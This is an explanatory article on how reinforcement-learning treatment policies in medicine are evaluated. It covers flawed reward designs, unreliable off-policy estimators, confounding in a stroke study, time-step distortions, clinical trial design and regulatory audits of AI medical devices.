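The AI Clinician made these problems widely known. In 2018 its developers used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the sepsis treatment it recommended was reliably better than doctors'. In a second set of hospital records, they also found that patients were least likely to die when their doctors had given doses close to those it recommended. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) later presented the system as a demonstration that reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

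The lower death rate is weak evidence on its own. Patients who get far more vasopressor than a policy recommends are often the sickest, so they would die more often even if the recommendations were useless.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) challenged the main estimate in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They tried four modern versions of importance sampling on sepsis records and judged all such methods unreliable for this problem. Unless a policy closely resembles what doctors already do, most patients get a weight of zero, and the result depends on a tiny fraction of them. Gottesman nonetheless published advice on evaluation in 2019 with Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician.

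### An accurate score for a bad reward

Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both take the reward as given, so even with perfect data they cannot show that it is the right one.

The sepsis reward in *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospitals calculate from vital signs to spot patients who are deteriorating. At each review, the reward subtracts the patient's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracts 1 more if the patient dies. Under the doctors' treatment, the total reward averaged −4.39 per patient. A policy that let every patient die at the first review would average no lower than −2, so an accurate estimator would rank it well above the doctors.

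Luo and colleagues were mainly testing the estimators. They compared ten policies under three rewards (survival, NEWS2, and the formula based on SOFA and lactate used by Raghu and colleagues). With nine measures, 13 groups of patients and five repetitions, this came to 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, one imitated doctors, and five were deliberately naive, such as giving random doses, no drugs, or the maximum dose to everyone.

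Some of the naive policies scored best. The table shows some of the results for the NEWS2 reward, where scores closer to zero are better. The last column uses a *doubly robust* method, which combines reweighting with a predictive model and should in theory be accurate if either part is.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust method |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
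| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors' actual average of −4.39 and higher than three of the four reinforcement learning policies. The doubly robust method gave every policy a much higher score than the doctors and ranked maximum doses second.

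Luo and colleagues treat a win by a naive policy as a sign that the estimator is unreliable. The NEWS2 reward could also produce such a win, because earlier deaths mean fewer subtractions. But when they repeated the test with a recalibrated model of doctors' behaviour, some naive policies beat the doctors under every reward, including the one for survival. No plausible account of intensive care explains that result, so it must be partly due to unreliable estimators.

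One problem is that a model has to estimate the probability that a doctor would give a certain dose. If the true probability is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the patient's weight doubles. Luo and colleagues found that the model made its largest errors on the treatments to which it assigned the lowest probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Recalibration, which was meant to help, made the largest weights even larger.

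Reinforcement learning did better in some groups. Among patients with volatile NEWS2 scores who were quickly getting out of danger, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues present this as a sign of its potential for individualised treatment, but random doses also beat the doctors, at −3.14, so the estimator fails the same basic check in this group.

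### Scoring a policy by rewards it was not trained on

Even when nobody can be sure which reward is right, a developer can test whether a policy depends on one version of it. Researchers in the Netherlands did this with records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for COVID-19. Their policies chose a ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure it maintains in the lungs at the end of each breath.

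The researchers would have preferred to use QALYs, but the data contained too little about life after discharge, so they combined short-term measures of lung function with a final reward for survival, a short stay and a good discharge destination. They tried six ratios between the short-term and final parts, from 0.25 to 8, and trained 69,120 models. Each model produced two policies, one unrestricted and one that could move each ventilator setting by only one step at a time.

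Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under the reward used to train them. When the researchers scored those policies under the other five ratios, only 9,635 still did well. The apparent success of the other 44% depended on a ratio that nobody had a strong reason to choose.

A failure in this test is more informative than a pass. All six rewards had the same components, so a policy could pass while ignoring something none of them measured, such as weakness after discharge. The scores also came from the same test patients, about 335 admissions. A policy that looked good because a few of those patients did well by chance would often look good under a similar reward too. One policy passed every numerical test but showed an unexplained bias against one combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure, which the researchers noticed only by examining its decisions.

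The approach would suit quality weights well. A developer could train a policy on Dutch EQ-5D weights and score it on German ones, or train it on the public's weights and score it on patients' own. Xu and colleagues compared medR with other sepsis policies using a single outside reward, so their comparison could not reveal dependence on the choice of reward.

### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

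Even a widely accepted outcome can be a misleading reward. Rhee, of the medical AI company JLK, studied 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Doctors give such patients drugs to prevent another clot. The learned policy chose among six options, mostly combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

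Rhee tested five kinds of learning algorithm and 14 rewards, though not every combination. In a first comparison, where all the algorithms used the same reward, none clearly did better than the doctors. One early reward gave each level of the modified Rankin Scale a utility weight, which makes it the closest of the 14 to a QALY. Training on that reward also showed no improvement, with an estimated gain of −0.0020.

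The main comparisons used conservative Q-learning, which deliberately gives low estimates to treatments that are rare in the records. The standard final reward came from the patient's Rankin score after three months:

*r* = −(Rankin score)/6 − 0.3 if she has died + 0.1 if her score is 0 or 1

The reward was 0.1 for a patient without symptoms, and the penalty for a death was 1.3. A smaller early reward depended on how stroke severity changed in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lacked that measurement.

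Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's gain over the doctors at +0.0069, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Rhee then subtracted 0.2 from the reward for patients who deteriorated markedly within 72 hours. The policy trained on this revised reward had an estimated gain of +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That gain is equivalent to only 0.06 of a level on the Rankin scale, although many readers would accept the result as strong evidence.

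A Rankin score depends on both the severity of the stroke and the treatment, and doctors choose treatments partly by severity. If the estimator does not properly separate the effects of severity and treatment, it can attribute patients' recovery to a treatment when they would have done well anyway. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding* because information about the patient's prognosis enters through the reward.

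To test for it, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 facts about her that did not include treatment. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The adjusted reward counts only the difference from the prediction:

*r* = −(Rankin score − predicted score)/6

A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 now gets a reward of +0.17, while one with a predicted score of 0.5 who ends at 1 gets -0.08. The standard reward would have been far higher for the second patient than for the first.

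| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome, standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Adjusted outcome and adjusted penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome, unadjusted | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
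| One-year outcome, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

The one-year results, from 35,744 patients, are the most convincing in the table. The two one-year final rewards differ only in whether they subtract the average score or each patient's predicted score, and their intervals do not overlap. The three-month comparison changes two things at once, because the adjusted reward also drops the extra points for death and good recovery.

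### What subtracting the prognosis tests

Rhee used a *two-by-two test* to find out which part of the reward produced the gain of +0.0101. The test adjusts the three-month outcome, the penalty for early deterioration, both, or neither. Rhee reports three of the four estimated gains, and the reported average effects imply the fourth.

| | Penalty unadjusted | Penalty adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome unadjusted** | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
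| **Outcome adjusted** | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting only the outcome lowers the estimate by 0.0167, more than twice the total fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025, so Rhee attributes 218.6% of the change to the outcome. Adjusting the penalty as well raises the estimate by 0.0090, although that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.279).

The predicted score is fixed before the policy or the doctors act, so adjusting for it shifts the true value of both by the same amount. With perfect estimates, the difference between them would not change. Swings this large therefore suggest that the estimator, the learned policy or both did not fully account for how ill patients were. One possible reason is that the policy's state contained only 421 facts about each patient, while the predictions used 743.

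The adjustment can also hide real benefits. If a drug works and doctors give it to nearly everyone with an irregular heartbeat, the prediction model will give those patients a fairly good prognosis that already includes the drug's benefit. This could realistically happen in the stroke data, where 90% of patients received a statin.

Rhee estimated the loss by adding invented treatment effects of known size to simulated outcomes. The adjusted data recovered 74% to 77% of these effects, and a separate calculation put the loss at 27% at most. Correcting for that loss raises the adjusted gain from +0.0033 to +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a Rankin level. But the calculation assumes that treatment helps everyone equally. The interval for the adjusted three-month gain also extends to 0.008 and includes the original estimate of +0.0069, so a very small real advantage remains possible.

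The *E-value*, a more familiar check, would have missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, but the information that undermined this result was already in the records. The E-value for the gain of +0.0101 was 18.37, which looks extremely robust. That figure is also uncertain, because Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion, and other reasonable assumptions about the number of independent repetitions give 36 or 302.

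Rhee checked the conclusion without reinforcement learning by comparing predicted outcomes with and without a statin. The apparent benefit fell by 75% after the adjustment, and by 90% among the 22% of patients for whom either choice was reasonably likely. Statins also showed no significant effect on further strokes of the same kind. This matters for the choice of reward because doctors prescribe statins mainly to prevent another stroke, and a disability score after three months may barely reflect whether they do.

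### Six checks

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for anyone who reports that a learned policy beats doctors:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation. If the values from training are at least twice as large, do not rely on them alone.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.
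4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Confirm the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether it holds across subgroups and hospitals.

The stroke policy failed the second check. Its effective sample size under the standard reward was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, even though each patient had only two decisions. The policy recommended anticoagulants without a statin much more often than doctors, who did so for 2.5% of patients. The largest single weight was close to 10^15. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which has its own assumptions.

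When Rhee applied the list to three well-known papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, none reported the first check or the last three. This is a little harsh on the AI Clinician, since fitted Q-evaluation has existed in its current form only since 2019. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet shown that policies that pass it do better in practice. It also doesn't check whether the outcome matters to patients, so a policy that reliably reduced lactate could pass all six checks.

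### Records that put treatments in the wrong order

The checks so far assume that the data show events in the order they happened. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning systems need regular steps, so developers group the records into intervals. The AI Clinician and many later sepsis systems use four-hour intervals.

Suppose a nurse finds at 13:00 that a patient's glucose is 15 millimoles per litre, which is high, and increases her insulin at 13:20. The interval runs from 12:00 to 16:00. If the state averages all the readings in that interval, it includes readings taken after the insulin was increased, so the policy learns from information the nurse did not have. Developers can avoid this by taking the state from the previous interval. But if the patient's glucose was normal before noon, the data then appear to show that the nurse gave extra insulin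 to a patient with normal glucose and that the patient's glucose then rose to 15.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for this reversal in real intensive-care patients on insulin. Grouping the records reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of paired glucose measurements and insulin changes. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate decisions into one.

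Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. The US drug regulator accepts this simulator in place of animal studies. A trained program acted as a competent clinician who made decisions at irregular times. They trained three algorithms on its records, with either the original timing or regular steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours.

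Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal this. On the grouped data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, because it used the same distorted records as the training. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

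The simulator probably exaggerates the damage in some respects. Its clinician acted at random intervals, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse, and its patients had fewer measurements that could compensate for lost detail. But regrouping data in time is common enough to matter. Of the 50 healthcare studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 did so, and 45 tested their policies only on historical records.

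Shorter steps may help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, although the pattern varied with their learning setup. In the diabetes simulator, filling in a decision every ten minutes worked better than two-hour steps but not as well as the original timing.

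Changing the step length also affects discounting and importance sampling. If a designer shortens the steps from four hours to one but leaves the discount factor at 0.99, survival after three days keeps 48% of its value instead of 83%. Importance sampling also has to multiply 72 ratios instead of 18, which usually shrinks the effective sample. Existing sepsis data can also contain subtler errors. When Luo and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician's dataset, they removed a variable for the fluid given in the current four hours because it was part of the treatment the policy was meant to choose.

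### What a test on records can rule out

A developer can reject some rewards without estimating the effect of any treatment. For example, calculating the score of a patient who dies immediately is enough to show that the NEWS2 reward is flawed. Similar calculations can identify rewards that favour endless intensive care or give credit for withholding dialysis. These calculations take minutes and should come before any training.

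Recorded data can also show that a claim of benefit is poorly supported. If random doses score as well as the learned policy, or if the policy's advantage vanishes after an adjustment that should make no difference, the estimate gives no good reason to prefer the policy to current care. This does not prove that the policy is harmful. An effective sample of 94 patients is too small to tell a good policy from a mediocre one, and Rhee's study could not reliably detect adjusted gains below about 0.006, which might still be worthwhile across a whole country.

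Passing these tests is much weaker evidence. If doctors' choices depended on something they never recorded, such as mottled skin, every estimator in use could give the same wrong answer, and only randomised evidence could settle the question.

Testing a QALY reward also requires outcome data that can be hard to obtain. Long follow-up is possible, since the stroke registry had one-year Rankin scores for 97% of patients from 2018 to 2023. But the patients without scores had more severe strokes on average, and Rankin scores must still be mapped to quality weights. Any errors in that mapping add to the errors in estimating treatment effects.

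The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for a short list of policies that stay close to current care, in a medical condition where doctors treat similar patients differently and those patients are followed up. It is least plausible when developers search a vast number of policies and report the one with the highest estimate, as they usually do.

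## Testing whether patients benefit

Only a trial can show what happens to patients when doctors follow a policy, but trials take years and expose people to advice that might be bad. A developer should therefore start one only after checking that patients rank outcomes the way the metric does, that the metric responds when a treatment helps or harms, and that clinicians judge the policy's advice to be sound.

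### Checks that come before a trial

Researchers can test whether the metric reflects what patients value by showing people who have had the condition pairs of realistic outcomes and asking which they would prefer. For sepsis, one pair might be sixteen days on a ventilator followed by a good recovery, and ten days on a ventilator followed by dialysis for life. The researchers then count how often the preferred outcome also scores better on the metric. If 200 people judge one pair each and the preferred outcome scores better in 75% of cases, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

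People also answer inconsistently. If they repeat only 85% of their answers a month later, and the inconsistencies are random, even a perfect metric would match only 92% of the answers. The pattern of mismatches is probably more useful than the rate. If most mismatches involve dialysis, for example, the metric gives dialysis the wrong weight. Clinicians can't answer for patients, because the two groups' preferences can conflict. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) includes this possibility in its simulations.

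A developer can test whether the metric responds to treatment by applying the reward formula to both groups in a finished randomised trial and comparing the average returns. The trial of the septic shock drug 546C88 would be a good choice because the drug increased deaths. The developer should drop a reward that gives the drug group the higher return, since one clear reversal is enough to reject a metric. A few old trials can't establish that a metric is a valid surrogate, and even 87 trials left doubts about SOFA.

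Next, the policy runs on live data while doctors treat patients as usual, without seeing its advice. Clinicians later review the cases where the policy and the doctors disagreed. They should not know which plan came from the computer, and they should see a random sample of disagreements as well as the most dramatic ones. If they review 300 random disagreements and find nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations among disagreements could still be as high as 1%. If the policy disagrees with doctors at a quarter of each patient's eighteen treatment reviews over three days, up to about 4% of patients could get at least one dangerous recommendation.

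*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (2026) is the protocol for an observational study that compares a system's ventilator advice with the settings clinicians choose. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's reward, which combines ventilator-free days with physiological targets. The study's main measure is the share of time that the clinicians' settings fall within the recommended ranges. It also records how long clinicians take to make a change after the system first proposes it. If clinicians regularly reach the same setting four hours after the system does, the system may speed up recovery, but it may also be proposing the change before it is safe.

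A silent run can miss some failures, because whenever the policy disagrees with the doctor, the patient gets the doctor's treatment, and the policy's next recommendation is based on the patient's condition after that treatment. For example, the doctors' insulin doses would keep correcting a patient's glucose, so slightly low recommendations would never cause the cumulative harm they caused in the diabetes simulator.

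### When the endpoint is the reward

Randomisation makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a trial gives a fair estimate of the policy's effect on whatever the researchers measure. If they measure the reward, they also measure its faults. Suppose a patient's score consists of real benefit plus distortion, meaning points that don't correspond to any benefit. Then

difference in score = difference in benefit + difference in distortion

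If a policy lowers benefit by 0.02 and raises distortion by 0.06 (invented figures), a trial with the score as its endpoint will tend to find a gain of 0.04. Enrolling more patients only makes the researchers more confident in that figure. A policy that discharges people too early would likewise succeed in a trial that measured length of stay.

Such a trial is still useful because it tests whether the policy achieves the predicted reward in real patients, though not whether the reward is a good one. It could expose a policy like the Korean stroke policy, whose apparent advantage probably came from the way researchers analysed the records.

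To test whether a policy benefits patients, researchers need an outcome that isn't part of its reward. The policy should have no control over how or when that outcome is measured, and follow-up should last beyond the period the reward covers. If the policy was trained on QALYs based on the EQ-5D questionnaire, researchers can't use the same questionnaire as an independent check. They could instead use a disease-specific questionnaire or count the days patients spend at home.

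### Therapist time for chronic pain

A trial of cognitive behavioural therapy that John Piette and colleagues published in 2022 largely met these conditions. The therapy helps people with chronic pain cope mentally and become more active. Therapists are scarce, so the researchers tested whether a learning system could decide which patients needed more therapist time. They randomised 278 people with chronic back pain, according to the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*. One group had ten 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist, seven and a half hours in total.

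Patients in the other group answered an automated call every day. According to the trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, they reported their step counts, how well they were functioning despite the pain, and whether they had practised their skills. Each week the system recommended a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a personalised recorded message from the therapist, as TechTarget explains.

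The protocol gave the system two aims, to improve functioning as much as possible across all patients and to keep each patient on the least demanding form of therapy. A system with those aims could have failed by moving patients to recorded messages as soon as their daily reports improved, even if the improvement didn't last.

The researchers therefore assessed patients at three and six months with the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, which asks how back pain limits everyday activities. The group with the learning system did at least as well as the standard group and used less than half the therapist time. At six months, about twice as many of its patients had a meaningful improvement in disability and in pain intensity (Healio, 2022).

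This is good evidence that the programme did not save therapist time by leaving patients worse off. But the outcome was not fully independent of the reward, because both relied on patients' own accounts of how they were functioning. A patient who learned to give cheerful answers might do so on both. The trial also compared whole programmes, and the daily calls may have helped patients whatever the system recommended. A comparison group with the same calls and a fixed timetable of sessions would have shown how much the learned policy added.

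### Insulin trials that measure glucose

Recent trials of insulin dosing have used endpoints much closer to the reward. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses either recommended by an AI system or set by senior specialists. The system appears to build on the one in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), which learned from rewards for patients' glucose levels. The earlier system's developers first tested it on 16 patients, without a comparison group.

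The main outcome in the 2025 trial was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. It averaged 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so Ying and colleagues could rule out the six-point disadvantage they had defined in advance as unacceptable. Doctors reviewed all 760 recommendations and adopted 752, so the trial tested the system's decisions almost unchanged.

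The design gave some protection against reward hacking because the main outcome came from a continuous sensor that played no part in treatment. Doses depended instead on fingertip tests before meals and at bedtime. If the system had produced good readings before meals by letting glucose fall too low overnight, the sensor would have detected the lows. Both groups spent similar amounts of time below the target range.

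Five days of sensor readings couldn't show whether better glucose control made patients healthier, because most complications of diabetes take longer to develop. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, shows that the usual primary endpoints are glucose and safety measures. Some trials last longer. In the University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026), people who followed an algorithm's weekly advice for 16 weeks increased their time in range from 54.1% to 75.3%. But only 30 people took part, and the main result was again time in range.

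Glucose is a better target than many because very high or very low levels clearly harm people. A hospital could reasonably use such a system during a short stay on this evidence, but it would need more evidence before letting the system manage someone's diabetes for twenty years.

### VentPilot and patients who were easier to treat

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. It learned from recorded care and intensive-care doctors' preferences. The study covered 4,296 adults: 3,002 for developing the system, 283 for testing it at the same Korean hospital and 1,011 for testing it at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Korean test group and 3.1 more in the Mayo Clinic group.

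Nobody had assigned these patients to be treated according to VentPilot's advice. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by a researcher who works on similar methods, points out that doctors may have agreed with the system more often when patients were easier to manage.

For example, suppose stable patients average 20 ventilator-free days and unstable patients average 8, whatever settings their doctors choose. If 60% of the patients with high agreement are stable, they average 15.2 days. If only 35% of those with low agreement are stable, they average 12.2. The high-agreement group averages 3.0 more ventilator-free days, even though the advice did not change any patient's outcome.

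Lee and colleagues reweighted patients to make the groups more alike. This would remove the difference in stability if the records captured stability well, but it can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the doctors, but it too relied on recorded care. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation.

The same caution applies to other policies that are judged by whether patients do better when their doctors' decisions match the policy. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* found that patients whose herbal prescriptions matched a learned policy were more likely to stay in remission, but warns that the match may just be a sign that those patients were better managed.

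*ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 model for deciding when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure in septic shock. The model's developers used the records of more than 14,000 patients to project that following it would reduce the odds of death by 19%. A common conversion gives that result an E-value of only about 1.46, which means that a fairly weak unrecorded factor could account for the whole result.

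Randomised evidence on automated ventilation has been less encouraging. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* appraises a 2025 trial of the same name, which compared a ventilator that adjusts itself with conventional ventilation under a protocol. The automated system did not increase ventilator-free days. This is a reason to be sceptical of a gain of three to five days, though it doesn't refute VentPilot, because the system tested was not a policy learned from hospital records.

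Another trial may succeed without showing whether patients benefit. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS* (2026) describes a plan to give clinicians feedback on four aspects of ventilation that can injure the lungs. The main endpoint combines those same four measures, while deaths and ventilator-free days are secondary outcomes. A good result on the main endpoint would show only that clinicians changed the settings.

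| System | What it aimed to improve | Main outcome reported or planned | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain therapy | Functioning, with less therapist time | Disability questionnaire | Yes |
| Insulin dosing, 2025 | Glucose levels | Time in glucose range | Yes |
| IntelliLung | Ventilator-free days and physiological targets | Agreement with clinicians | No |
| VentPilot | Ventilator care, using doctors' preferences | Ventilator-free days | No |

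### What authorisation tells a hospital

A regulator may authorise a system without checking whether it helps patients, though a hospital might assume otherwise. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered prospective trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the devices to such trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had trials with patient-centred outcomes.

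Abulibdeh and colleagues classified each trial by its primary endpoint. They counted deaths, serious illness, disability and quality of life as patient-centred, as well as hospital admissions when these were the primary endpoint, but not diagnostic accuracy or physiological measurements. By this rule, the disability questionnaire in the pain trial would count, but time in glucose range would not. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured processes such as workflow. The count of 34 may be too high, because their own breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective.

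An earlier audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found similar results. Of 691 devices, six had reported data from randomised trials and three had reported patient outcomes. The number of devices keeps growing. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026.

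These counts provide little direct evidence about learned treatment policies, because radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices and only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues could also have missed unregistered or unpublished studies, and they did not compare AI devices with other devices. But most AI devices reach the American market by a route in which the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product and doesn't have to run a new trial. A hospital therefore can't tell from authorisation whether a policy's reward was well chosen.

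Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in stages: tests on varied historical data before authorisation, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and then a trial of at least 2,000 patients with patient-centred outcomes. A trial of that size could also compare policies trained on two different rewards.

### Randomising patients between rewards

The trials described so far compared a policy with ordinary care or with another programme, so none could show whether a different reward would have produced a better policy. To find out, researchers could train policies on the same records, with the same algorithm and permitted treatments, changing only the reward, and then randomise patients between the policies.

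*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a precedent outside medicine. It tested policies that chose what help to give people who were making decisions with AI. The policies were designed to promote accurate decisions, learning, or both. The experiment also included a policy that chose support at random. A hospital trial would have to use usual care instead of the random policy.

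A trial in patients on ventilators could compare a policy trained on ventilator-free days with one trained on changes in SOFA plus survival. A third group would get usual care, because the better of the two policies might still be worse than what doctors already do. Researchers should train several policies for each reward and divide patients among them, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. The main outcome could be the EQ-5D weight after six months, which neither reward includes.

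Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.03 between two groups. Kept up for a year, that is worth about 11 days in full health. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.03² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The two policy groups would need about 2,180 patients between them, and a usual-care group would add 1,090. Comparing all three groups with each other would take somewhat more patients, to allow for the extra tests.

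That is the optimistic figure. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Difference of 0.03, standard deviation of 0.25 | 1,090 |
| 20% of patients don't return the questionnaire | 1,360 |
| Doctors override some advice, and the difference shrinks to 0.024 | 1,700 |
| A quarter of patients die and score 0 | 2,420 |
| The true difference is 0.015 | 4,360 |

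In intensive care, leaving out patients who died could make a harmful policy look better, as with SOFA. Scoring deaths as 0 avoids this but spreads the scores out. If survivors average 0.70 and a quarter of patients die, the standard deviation rises from 0.25 among survivors to about 0.37 among all patients.

A trial can use fewer patients if it randomises only those for whom the two policies recommend different treatments. If the policies disagree for only 30% of patients, the other 70% can't contribute to any difference between them, so an average difference of 0.03 across everyone means 0.10 among the patients who are affected. Researchers could find these patients by running both policies on each new patient without affecting care. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 98 patients per group, so researchers would have to screen about 650 people instead of randomising 2,180. This design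 would help most with single decisions, such as the first drug for high blood pressure. Ventilator settings are chosen again every few hours, so the policies would eventually disagree about almost every patient.

The researchers should also score every group on both rewards. If the policy trained on ventilator-free days produced the most ventilator-free days but the lowest EQ-5D weights, that would be strong evidence of reward hacking. A tie on the EQ-5D would be harder to interpret, because both rewards might be adequate or the policies might have recommended nearly the same treatment.

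### Monitoring and when to retire a target

A successful trial shows that one version of a policy worked in the hospitals that took part. After authorisation, Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend strict version control, checks for drift (changes over time in the patients or in the system's performance) and a new validation when certain events occur. If the policy was trained on a summary metric, the hospital also has to keep measuring something other than the reward, because the reward may keep rising after patients have stopped benefiting.

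A hospital needs about 545 completed questionnaires to detect a fall of 0.03 in the average EQ-5D weight against a known baseline, with the same power and significance level as before. At ten a week, collecting them takes about a year. Deaths, readmissions and cases where doctors override the policy's advice are recorded sooner, so the hospital should decide in advance how many of each would make it suspend the policy.

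Outcomes can also get worse because sicker patients arrive. A hospital can allow for this by continuing to randomise a small share of patients to usual care, as long as doctors don't know whether usual care or the system's advice is better for those patients. This would also keep the records useful to later developers. When doctors adopt nearly all of a system's advice, as in the insulin trial, the new records contain almost no examples of other treatments, so they can't show whether another treatment would have worked better.

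When patients do worse, checking the reward can help identify the cause. If the reward has also fallen, the policy is no longer performing well on its training target, perhaps because the patients or the hospital's equipment have changed. Retraining on recent data may help. If the reward has held steady or risen, the target itself is probably the problem, and retraining on it could make matters worse. The hospital should then suspend every policy trained on that target for the same kind of decision, including any that still seem to be working.

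A target may also need replacing before any patient is harmed. Revisions such as SOFA-2 and the new UK quality weights change what a score means, so developers should check whether retraining on the new version would change the policy's recommendations. A new treatment is also a reason to recheck the target, but one that is easier to overlook. A metric that ranks three drugs correctly can still rank a fourth too high, because the new drug improves the score in a different way. A hospital should repeat the early checks before it lets a policy prescribe the new drug, even if nothing else has changed.
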